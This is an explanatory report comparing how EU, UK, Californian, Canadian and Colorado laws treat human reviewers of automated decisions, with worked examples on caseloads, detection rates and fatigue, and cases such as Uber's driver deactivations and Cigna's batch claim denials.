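# How human oversight requirements account for reviewers' availability, competence and fatigue

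## What human reviewers of automated decisions do

Human review of an automated decision means a person examines a system's output and can accept, change or stop it. Public offices, banks, employers, hospitals and border agencies use automated systems to judge benefit claims, loan applications, job candidates, scans and passports. Many laws, including the EU's AI Act, require a person to oversee at least some of these systems. The rules call these people overseers, operators or supervisors, and this report calls them all reviewers. The organisation that builds a system is its provider, and the one that uses it is its deployer. The deployer normally appoints the reviewer and sets the caseload.

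Reviewers run out of time, get cases they don't understand, stop expecting errors and get tired. Some rules account for these problems in detail, while others require only that a reviewer be present.

### What counts as an automated decision

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) is draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, on automated decision-making (ADM) under the UK version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It treats a decision as a conclusion, reached after some analysis, that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. For example, a lettings platform makes a decision when it weighs a person's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour and then blocks the lease. A shop terminal that declines a type of card does not, because the shop's owner chose beforehand which cards to take.

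The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), uses a wider definition that includes systems running on fixed rules without AI. A benefits system that refuses anyone whose recorded savings exceed a ceiling could fall under this definition but not the narrower one. The difference matters less to the reviewer, since the savings record may be wrong either way.

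The UK provisions apply when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and involves no "meaningful human involvement". The ICO gives the example of a social security system that works out by itself whether someone is entitled to a benefit, and how much. Adding a person to the process can take a decision outside these provisions, so deployers have a reason to add one whether or not that person can do anything useful. The ICO responds by asking for active involvement rather than a token gesture. Its guidance was not yet final in November 2026, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed it as forthcoming.

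### Where the reviewer stands

A reviewer can approve outputs before they take effect, watch a system as it runs, or check a sample of its outputs afterwards.

Most people probably picture the reviewer's job as approval. In an example from the ICO, an employer's clocking-in system flags a worker who has been late on a set number of days. The HR manager looks at the data and decides whether to issue a warning, and nothing happens to the worker until then. The ICO insists that the person be involved while the outcome can still change.

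The timing of human review was also at issue when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber in August 2026. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), Uber's software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and drivers with persistently low ratings could lose their accounts permanently, both without adequate human review. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Uber said it would appeal. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* records that the case rests on the GDPR's Article 22, on automated individual decisions, and Article 13, on what a company must tell people about their data.

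Passport gates are a common example of a person monitoring an automated system as it runs. The gates at UK airports compare a traveller's face with the image on the passport chip and let the traveller through if the two match. A monitoring officer watches the gates on screens and can intervene, but does not approve each traveller. *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (2024), by the UK's Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI), describes an intervention at Stansted after a gate's exit doors stuck open. The officer noticed at once, left the desk, intercepted the passenger and checked with a colleague that the system had cleared the last person through.

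Travellers whom a gate rejects go to a different officer at a desk. Sending a case from the system to a person is called escalation, or deferral in machine learning. The officer at the desk sees only the travellers the gate has rejected, and so cannot catch an impostor it has accepted.

Sampling suits a welfare agency that issues too many decisions to check one by one. The agency lets all the decisions take effect, and a reviewer later examines a representative subset. The EDPS points out that harm may already have happened by the time anyone looks, and that people outside the sample may never learn of an error in their case. The ICO does not accept ad hoc spot checks as meaningful involvement, because they leave some decisions unchecked. Sampling can still reveal patterns that don't show in single cases, such as a system misreading the same field on every form from one group of claimants.

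Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide the work differently, into three layers. The real-time layer covers both approval and live monitoring. In the systemic layer, people look at aggregate data over days or weeks and redesign or retrain the system. In the compliance layer, they enforce regulations and contracts. One person may work in more than one layer. For example, a radiologist can correct a single report and also tell the developers about a pattern of errors.

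When considering reviewers' availability, it helps to distinguish approval from live monitoring. Cases wait in a queue if an approver falls asleep, whereas automated gates keep opening even if the person watching them is asleep.

### Counting what a reviewer catches

Suppose a benefits office makes 1,000 automated decisions a day, of which 30 are wrong. The error prevalence, or share of outputs under review that are wrong, is 3%. One reviewer checks every decision before it goes out. She catches 80% of the wrong ones (her detection rate) and misses the other 20% (her miss rate). She also mistakenly overturns 5% of the right ones (her false-alarm rate).

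| | She overturns | She lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Right decisions | about 48 | about 922 | 970 |

The reviewer detects 80% of wrong decisions, but only a third of the decisions she overturns were wrong. If every right decision she overturns becomes a wrong one, claimants receive about 54 wrong decisions a day, compared with 30 without a reviewer. Her false-alarm rate would have to be about 2.5% for the two totals to be equal.

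The severity of errors matters as well as their number. If the system wrongly refuses people who can't pay their rent, and the reviewer makes small overpayments, the office may reasonably prefer the 54.

The system's error rate matters as much as the reviewer's skill. If the same reviewer checks a worse system, with 300 wrong decisions in 1,000, she corrects 240, misses 60 and overturns 35 correct ones. Her review reduces the number of wrong decisions from 300 to 95. A reviewer of fixed ability therefore helps most when the system is often wrong, and can introduce more errors than she corrects when it is rarely wrong.

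These terms come from signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell a signal from background noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs. The theory always considers the two rates together, because anyone can reach a detection rate of 100% by rejecting everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) says that a test that scores only the errors caught "rewards suspicion". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment with language models as reviewers, reports a 99% detection rate alongside a 58% false-alarm rate. A reviewer with those rates at the benefits office would catch practically all 30 errors but also overturn about 563 correct decisions.

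The office sees only the totals, about 72 overturned decisions and 928 approved ones, and not the breakdown in the table above. The six misses are counted among the 928 approved decisions.

### Time, knowledge, power, alertness and sleep

Five properties of the reviewer affect these rates:

- Availability: whether the deployer can reach a reviewer in time, and whether the reviewer has enough time for each case.
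- Competence: knowledge of the subject under decision and of the system's typical failures.
- Authority: the power to overrule the system without penalty.
- Attention: readiness to notice a wrong output when it comes, including after a long run of right ones.
- Fatigue: reduced capacity caused by lack of sleep, time of day, long work or many decisions already made.

These are easy to confuse, but a hypothetical case can separate them. Four reviewers at a benefits office each see the same wrong decision: the system has refused a claim because it read a single payment of back wages as monthly income. All four are free to overrule the system, but each lacks exactly one thing needed to correct the error.

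Ada lacks time. She has to clear all 1,000 decisions in a seven-and-a-half-hour shift, which leaves 27 seconds for each. She knows how the office treats back wages and she is alert, but the payslip is two screens away and she never opens it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) put psychologists and computer scientists under similar time pressure. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They often tried to check every test and found that approach ineffective and frustrating.

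Ben has the whole day to review twenty files. He reads the payslip carefully but approves the refusal because he doesn't know that a one-off payment shouldn't count as monthly income, or that the system often makes this mistake.

Carla, a reviewer, knows the rules, has plenty of time and slept eight hours, but she misses a wrong figure because the last sixty files were all correct. She would have found it if a colleague had told her that one of the next five files was wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns of this effect in oversight work where failures are rare. Psychologists call the fall in detection over a long watch the vigilance decrement. A reviewer may also accept the system's answer instead of checking it, a tendency known as automation bias.

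David is short of sleep because he sat up all night with a sick child. He opens the payslip, reads it twice, loses track of what he is reading and approves it. A warning that an error is coming would help him less than it would help Carla, and he would probably miss common errors as well as rare ones.

The office's log lists all four cases as reviewed and approved. More colleagues would help Ada and a training course would help Ben, but neither would do much for David, who should have stopped work for the day.

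Authority is not among these four because it can fail when everything else is in order. Poland's employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers had the formal power to change the result, but the EDPS recounts that some local managers discouraged or prohibited them from using it. Gaube and colleagues define authority as access or permission and list willingness to act separately. The Polish case shows why "without penalty" belongs in the definition, because an adviser with permission could still have good reason not to use it.

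Lists of requirements for human reviewers can easily omit fatigue. Sterz and colleagues' *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four widely used requirements. In the summary by Faas and colleagues, a reviewer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise risks, self-control (which rules out a reviewer who is exhausted or drunk) and the right intentions. The EDPS's version replaces self-control with "agency", the ability to override the system. The EDPS recommends healthy working hours elsewhere in the same paper, but a deployer who followed only its four conditions could assign an exhausted reviewer.

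### Four ways a rule can treat the reviewer

A rule can require a reviewer, set the reviewer's working conditions, specify the steps of the review, or require a measured result. The table gives an invented example of each type for the benefits office.

| Type of rule | Example | How errors can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Existence rule | A person must review every refusal. | The person has 27 seconds per file. |
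| Condition rule | Reviewers must hold a caseworker's licence and handle at most 100 files a day. | A qualified reviewer with time to spare approves without reading. |
| Procedure rule | The reviewer must open the payslip and write down a view before seeing the system's answer. | The reviewer follows each step and misunderstands the payslip. |
| Result rule | Reviewers must catch at least 80% of wrong decisions and overturn at most 2% of right ones. | The office tests its reviewers on easy errors, and the real ones are hard. |

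Rules often mix the types. The ICO starts from a legal test of existence, whether there was meaningful human involvement, and defines it through five criteria. The reviewer should assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome, be able to influence it, have the discretion and authority to change it, have suitable training and qualifications, and take the relevant data into account. These criteria include both conditions, such as training, and steps, such as looking at the data. None of them sets a number of minutes per case or hours on shift, or covers how many errors the reviewer catches.

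Border Force's operating procedure for passport gates recommends at most 30 minutes of continuous monitoring and sets a ceiling of one hour. The inspectorate, the ICIBI, found in 2021 that ports were not keeping to this. In its *Response to the ICIBI's report on ePassport gates*, the Home Office accepted a recommendation to enforce the one-hour limit and reported that it had reissued its instructions. The ICIBI reported that when inspectors returned in May 2023, they watched officers at Stansted monitor the gates for an hour and 45 minutes, and an officer at Luton told them of a stint of almost two hours. Because the limit is a set number of minutes, an inspector needs only a clock and a roster to establish a breach. The inspectors did not measure whether officers missed more after the first hour.

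A rule that sets a required result for oversight is harder to apply, because someone has to measure how well reviewers catch wrong decisions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not work, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) wrote in 2025 that standard metrics of how well human oversight performs were urgently needed. One practical obstacle is that nobody knows in advance which of the day's 1,000 decisions are wrong. Airport security software gets around this by projecting fictional threats into the X-ray images of real bags and telling the screener afterwards whether they caught them. A known mistake placed among real cases is called a seeded error, and a benefits office could create one by adding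 a refusal it knows to be wrong to the reviewer's queue.

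## What general laws require of the reviewer

General laws differ in the role they give a reviewer. Under data protection law in the EU, the UK and California, a decision that a person has meaningfully reviewed falls outside some of the rules on automated decisions, so regulators and courts have to decide whether the review was meaningful. The EU's AI Act and Platform Work Directive, and Canada's directive for federal departments, require the deployer to provide a reviewer in at least some cases. Many of these laws also let the person affected ask for a human to review the decision afterwards.

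Most of the general laws, or the official guidance on them, cover the reviewer's knowledge and power to overrule the system. None sets a minimum time per case, a maximum caseload or a limit on hours at the screen.

### What the AI Act requires of providers

The AI Act's rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that decide who gets public benefits, score people's credit, filter job applications or help examine asylum claims. A deployer can't take a system out of this category by adding a reviewer. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect a system's classification because it doesn't change its purpose.

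Article 14 deals mainly with how the provider designs the system. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the product, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Either way, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

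- understand what it can and can't do, and spot when it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system so that it halts safely.

The article qualifies the whole list with the words "as appropriate and proportionate". Automation bias is the only human weakness it names, so a provider could comply by warning reviewers about over-reliance and do nothing about fatigue or the vigilance decrement in a reviewer who has been watching correct outputs for three hours.

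Article 14 also doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. Someone who watches the system run and can stop it may be enough, if that suits the risk.

The exception is remote biometric identification, which means recognising people by comparing them with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. Suppose a stadium's cameras match a face in the crowd to a list of banned supporters, in a country that allows this. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify the match before the stadium acts on it. The passport gates described earlier fall outside this rule because they only check that a traveller is the person in the passport.

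EU or national lawmakers can also lift the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A wrong match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exemption removes the second check from some of the cases where it would matter most.

A second person helps most when the two work independently. If each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4%. If the second person copies the first, the figure stays at 20%. The word "separately" suggests independent work, but the article doesn't require the deployer to hide one person's answer from the other.

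### What the AI Act requires of deployers

*Article 26*, in a European Commission copy that predates the July 2026 amendments, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The article defines none of these terms, so "support" could mean enough colleagues and enough time to read each file, or only access to IT help.

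Article 26 also preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The benefits office from the previous section could plausibly argue that this freedom covers how many of its 1,000 daily decisions go to each reviewer. A claimant could also plausibly argue that a reviewer with 27 seconds per file doesn't have the necessary support.

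The provider could settle the question in its instructions for use, which Article 26 requires the deployer to follow, for example by stating that one person should review no more than 100 refusals a day. Providers have a commercial reason not to set such a limit, because a product is harder to sell if its instructions show that it needs many reviewers.

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to the staff of any provider or deployer, not only those working with high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act, weakened this duty in 2026. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee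 that any individual reaches a particular level. KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) welcomed this as a pragmatic change that kept the duty in place.

The new wording shouldn't lower the standard for reviewers of high-risk systems, because it limits only the obligation in Article 4. Article 26 separately requires reviewers to have the "necessary" competence. An employer could therefore meet Article 4 by offering a course that half its staff fail, but would breach Article 26 if it assigned oversight of its hiring software to someone who had failed.

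Deployers that breach Article 26 risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined and how much, so a benefits office may face a smaller fine than a bank for the same failure, or no fine.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

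The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as benefits, credit and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices.

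According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, a high-risk system already on the market or in use by the relevant date will be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that installs hiring software in November 2027 and never significantly alters it could therefore stay outside these rules indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. Until then, the Act might not require a benefits office with an existing system to appoint a competent reviewer, although data protection law already applies to it.

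The Act obliges the Commission to write guidelines on applying these requirements, including Articles 14 and 26. Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026) reported in January that the Commission would develop guidance on many practical issues that year. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists the high-risk requirements and the obligations of deployers among them. The Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk and took comments until 23 June 2026. Guidance on the obligations themselves would come later, according to Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act*. Until then, deployers have only the general wording of the two articles to work from.

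The template for fundamental rights impact assessments may prove as useful as the guidelines. Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it, and to describe their human oversight. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a draft questionnaire for this on 16 November 2026, with comments open until 15 January 2027. Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and notify a market surveillance authority of the results. Including a question about the expected number of cases per reviewer would give the authority a figure that the Act does not require.

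### Reviewers under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

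The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR gives the reviewer a different role from the one in the AI Act. The article doesn't apply if a bank's loan officer really makes the decision, but if the officer only clicks "confirm", it applies and the bank needs one of the exceptions.

The description of the person who intervenes comes not from Article 22 itself but from guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Organisations should also record the degree of human involvement and the stage at which it happens, but the guidelines set no minimum time for the person's review.

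The GDPR and the AI Act can therefore treat the same reviewer differently. Suppose a bank lets its system refuse loans automatically while an employee watches a dashboard and can switch the system off. That might be adequate oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act. Each refusal would probably still be a solely automated decision under the GDPR, because nobody took part in refusing that applicant.

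### How courts have judged human involvement

Two Amsterdam courts reached opposite conclusions about Uber's reviewers. Several drivers challenged Uber's decision to deactivate their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software flagged suspicious activity, specialist staff then investigated, and two employees had to agree before an account was closed. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this and found that the deactivations were not solely automated.

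The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that, although two employees had agreed on the decisions, Uber had not shown that their part was much more than symbolic. Among other gaps, the court noted that Uber had not explained the employees' qualifications and level of knowledge.

In the appeal ruling, a written procedure with two reviewers was not enough without proof of what the reviewers did and knew, so deployers need to be able to prove both.

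In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gives banks a score for how likely a person is to repay. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision.

The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court, a score that was too low led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court was concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

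Under the judgment, what people do with an output matters as well as what they are allowed to do. A loan officer may have full authority to lend to someone with a low score, but if officers almost never do so, that authority makes little difference to applicants.

Agreement with the system is weak evidence on its own, though. In the benefits office example, 97% of the system's decisions are right, so a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. A reviewer who never opened a file could also approve 97% by overturning thirty decisions at random. To tell the two reviewers apart, a court would need to know which decisions each overturned and why. Neither the Amsterdam courts nor the Court of Justice set a minimum time per case or a minimum rate of disagreement.

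### The UK after the 2025 Act

The UK kept the GDPR's Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards.

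These articles contain the test of "meaningful human involvement" described earlier. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the equivalent part of the Data Protection Act for law enforcement, now uses the same test. Neither version specifies how long a review must take or what qualifications the reviewer needs. Under the main regime, whoever applies the test must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling.

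In practice, many reviewers now become involved at a later stage. Under the old rule, an organisation needed a person to take part before the decision unless an exception applied. It can now fully automate many significant decisions, as long as it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive information such as health data. The regulator describes the result as "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

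This could help reviewers, because they would see a few contested cases instead of a thousand routine ones. But it leaves out everyone who doesn't complain. If a claimant is wrongly refused and assumes the office must be right, no person will ever look at the file.

The UK regulator's draft guidance gives more detail on meaningful involvement through the five criteria in the previous section. The consultation closed on 29 May, and Hogan Lovells (2026) expected a final version in the summer, but it had still not been published in November. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) keeps the older guidance available in the meantime.

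Organisations already seem to struggle with the test. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The regulator also spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment and found that employers often rely solely on automated tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making*. This sample is too small to show how common the problem is in the UK, but it shows that an employer can have a recruitment team and still have nobody who really reviews the software's rejections.

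Article 22D lets ministers make the test more precise through regulations describing cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. The regulations could, for instance, exclude review by someone who handles more than a certain number of files an hour.

### California, Canada and Colorado

California's privacy regulator has written one of the more exact definitions of a reviewer. Its rules on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses that already use it for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Significant decisions include those on lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare.

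The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can show that a person is still involved only if a reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. Otherwise the business generally has to notify people before using the technology, let them opt out, and explain on request how it was used. It often doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a reviewer with similar knowledge and authority.

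The California test would catch some of the failures in the earlier example of four reviewers. Ada would fail it because she never opened the payslip and so did not analyse the relevant information. David, who read the payslip while short of sleep, would probably meet its formal requirements. The rules address lack of time indirectly, by requiring the reviewer to do certain work, and don't address tiredness.

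Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making dates from 2019 and covers federal departments. A department first assesses a system's likely impact on a scale from I to IV. Level I effects are minor and easily reversed, while level IV effects are very serious and irreversible. The system can decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

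The required training also rises with the level. Level II calls for documentation on how the system works, level III adds training courses, and level IV adds repeat courses and a way to verify that staff have completed them. The directive is unusual in tying a reviewer's preparation to the harm a mistake could do. But it does not tie the time a reviewer spends to that harm, so a fully trained reviewer could still make a level IV decision after looking at the file for two minutes.

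Colorado's broad AI law, SB 24-205, passed in 2024 and gave people a chance to appeal adverse decisions in areas such as employment, lending and housing. The appeal had to allow for human review if technically feasible, unless an appeal was not in the person's best interest, for example because delay could endanger their life. The original text did not specify the reviewer's qualifications, authority or caseload. In August 2025 the legislature moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026 to give itself time to reconsider the law, so the 2024 wording may not reflect the duty today.

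### Platform work

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organise work through apps, such as ride-hailing and delivery platforms. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to bring it into national law. The directive applies to decisions that automated systems take or support, so a platform can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer.

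It is also the only law in this comparison with a general staffing duty. Article 10 requires platforms to ensure "sufficient human resources" to oversee automated decisions and evaluate their impact on workers. These staff must have the necessary competence, training and authority, including authority to override the system. They are also protected from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing the job. The case of Poland's employment service, described earlier, shows why such protection can matter.

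The directive requires a human being to make the most serious decisions from the start, which are those that restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or do equivalent harm. But it sets no conditions of competence or authority for this person. The conditions in Article 10 apply to the people who oversee the system and evaluate its impact. A platform could try to give suspensions to a less qualified team and argue that it had complied. Member states could close this gap in national law, since the directive lets them go further.

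Workers can also ask for a review of a decision, and Article 11 gives the platform two weeks to send a reasoned written reply. The deadline limits how long the worker waits, but it doesn't set a minimum amount of work on the case. If 3,000 drivers ask for a review in the same week, a platform with two reviewers could meet the deadline by giving each case a few minutes.

The deadlines can also conflict. The platform has two weeks to answer a request after receiving it, but must correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights within two weeks of the decision. Suppose it suspends a driver on 1 March and the driver asks for a review on 11 March. Read literally, the directive requires the platform to correct a wrongful suspension by 15 March, ten days before its reply is due.

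### Time, staffing and fatigue compared

The table gives the position of each law. "Blank" means that the law has no specific requirement on the point.

| Law | Reviewer's competence and authority | Time per case | Staffing | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Necessary competence, training, authority and support | Blank | Two people for remote biometric matches, with exceptions; otherwise blank | Blank |
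| GDPR, Article 22 | Not in the article; guidelines ask for both | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | "Meaningful" involvement; draft guidance asks for training and authority | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| California's rules | Must know how to interpret the output and be able to change the decision | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| Canada's directive | Training rises with impact level; a person makes the final decision at levels III and IV | Blank | Blank | Blank |
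| Colorado, 2024 text | Human review on appeal, if technically feasible | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Competence, training, authority and protection from dismissal for those who oversee the system | Blank; two weeks to answer a request | "Sufficient human resources", with no number | Blank |

None of the seven texts covers reviewer fatigue or how much time a reviewer has for each case. The GDPR, the UK law, California's rules, Canada's directive and Colorado's 2024 text don't cover staffing either.

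Deployers are still constrained where a general law sets no specific requirement. Reviewers are usually employees, so ordinary law on working hours and rest protects them. That law limits total working time but doesn't address how long someone can watch a screen before missing things. A regulator could also treat an impossible caseload as proof that the reviewer's involvement wasn't meaningful or that support was lacking, but it would have to base this on general wording, which the deployer could dispute.

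### The case for and against open wording

The best reason for general laws to leave out numbers, such as a minimum review time, is that cases differ so much. Twenty-seven seconds may be plenty to check whether a camera has misread a number plate, but not to review an asylum claim. A ten-minute minimum would waste most of the number-plate reviewer's day and still be far too short for the asylum claim. The AI Act covers both simple and complicated systems, which is why Article 14 requires oversight to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

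Numerical requirements can also protect the deployer. If the law set a minimum of two minutes per file, an office could keep each file open for two minutes and claim to have reviewed it. Open wording lets a court examine more than whether the procedure was followed. Article 22 sets no requirement for what reviewers must know, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal could still consider what Uber's employees knew. Uber would have found it easier to satisfy a rule that two people must agree.

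The same litigation also shows the drawback of a general standard. Two courts examined Uber's process and disagreed about whether the human involvement was real, and the drivers waited two years between the rulings. Most people who lose an account or a benefit won't go to court. A deployer that wants to comply can't tell from the word "meaningful" whether it needs three reviewers or thirty, and one that wants to save money can choose three and defend the choice later.

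McClune (2026) complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* that the new rules demand competence, training and authority, but nobody explains exactly how to provide or enforce them, or who the reviewer should be. The complaint about enforcement goes too far, because the AI Act sets fines and gives authorities powers to investigate. But an authority still has to show that a deployer fell short of a standard, which is hard when the standard has no figures. An inspector can check the passport-gate limit with a clock, but an inspector who suspects that a bank's loan officers are overloaded would first have to establish how much work is too much.

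McClune also mentions contractors who graded answers for OpenAI and lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. A requirement for competence and authority would not necessarily have prevented this. Competent people may still look for shortcuts when they have too much work, and a rule that covers only reviewers' competence and authority won't reveal that.

The argument for flexibility is strong for a law that covers every sector, but much weaker for a single deployer with a single system. The benefits office knows how many decisions it makes, how long a payslip takes to read and how many reviewers it employs. A law could leave the time per case open and still require the office to set its own figure, justify it and show an inspector whether it kept to it. Some sector rules, such as the US limit on how many cervical slides one person may examine in a day, go further and set a number themselves.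 None of the general laws in the table requires the office to set even its own figure for time per case.

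## Availability: enough time, and in time

The benefits office would have to define an available reviewer before setting its own figure for time per case. The term could mean someone the office has assigned, someone others can reach, someone with enough time for each case, or someone who can act before a wrong decision does harm.

Suppose four reviewers share the office's 1,000 daily decisions. After breaks, meetings and training, each has six hours a day to review 250 files, or about 86 seconds per file. Elena, one of the four, takes five minutes to check a file properly, including the payslip.

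| What "available" can mean | Is Elena available? |
|---|---|
| The office has assigned someone | Yes. Her name is on the rota. |
| Others can reach her | Yes. She is at her desk all day and answers the phone. |
| She has enough time for each case | No. She needs five minutes and has 86 seconds. |
| She can act before harm occurs | Only if the office holds each decision until she has checked it. |

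An inspector who looked at the rota and rang Elena's desk would find nothing wrong.

Whether the reviewer can act before harm occurs depends mostly on the software. If it sends all refusal letters at five o'clock, she is too late for any file she hasn't opened by then. If it holds all decisions until she has finished, people entitled to money wait longer for it. The office could reduce both problems by paying approved claims at once and holding only the refusals until she has reviewed them.

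The time a reviewer needs also depends on the question. In an EDPS example, judging whether a photo shows a traffic offence takes longer than checking that the same photo shows a person driving. The EDPS also points out that organisations typically adopt automated systems to make decisions faster, so a manager may see five minutes of review as losing the time the system was supposed to save.

### How many cases fit into a day

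The four reviewers have 1,440 minutes a day between them. At five minutes each, they can review 288 of the 1,000 decisions. Reviewing all of them would take 5,000 minutes, which would require 14 reviewers. The office can therefore hire ten more people, cut the time per decision to 86 seconds or leave 712 decisions unreviewed.

If the office picks the 288 files at random, its reviewers will see about 9 of the 30 wrong decisions. At the 80% detection rate from the earlier example, they will correct about 7, and the other 23 or so will go out uncorrected.

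Rushing through all 1,000 files could catch more errors than reviewing the sample. The reviewers would see all 30 wrong decisions and would correct more than 7 if they caught more than about 23% of them. But they would also see 970 right decisions, compared with about 279 in the sample. At a 5% false-alarm rate, they would introduce about 48 new errors a day instead of 14. Which approach is better depends on how much accuracy the reviewers lose when they hurry, which the office can't work out from staffing figures.

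Any deployer can use the same calculation. The number of cases its reviewers can review is the number of reviewers times the minutes each has for files, divided by the minutes a case needs. A platform company could use this to quantify the "sufficient human resources" that the Platform Work Directive requires.

### Cigna, Poland and Robodebt

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at Cigna, an American health insurer. The software compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures Cigna would cover for it. When the two didn't match, a company doctor signed the denial, often in a batch. According to internal documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

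At an average of 1.2 seconds a claim, the doctors spent about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or about 70 people working full time. In the 100 hours, they could have given five minutes to only one claim in 250, with no time left for the others.

Cigna replied that the system sped up payments to doctors, and that it didn't deny anyone care because the review took place after treatment. Some claims may have needed only a glance, such as those with a plainly wrong code. But a patient whose insurer denies a claim after treatment may still have to pay the bill. The reviewers were doctors with the authority to approve claims, but that authority probably made little difference when they spent 1.2 seconds on each one.

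The EDPS lists excessive workloads among the reasons advisers at Poland's employment service couldn't properly supervise the algorithm that sorted job seekers. The advisers also had too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that advisers changed fewer than one result in a hundred. That must be partly because managers discouraged overrides, so the figure doesn't show how much difference more time would have made.

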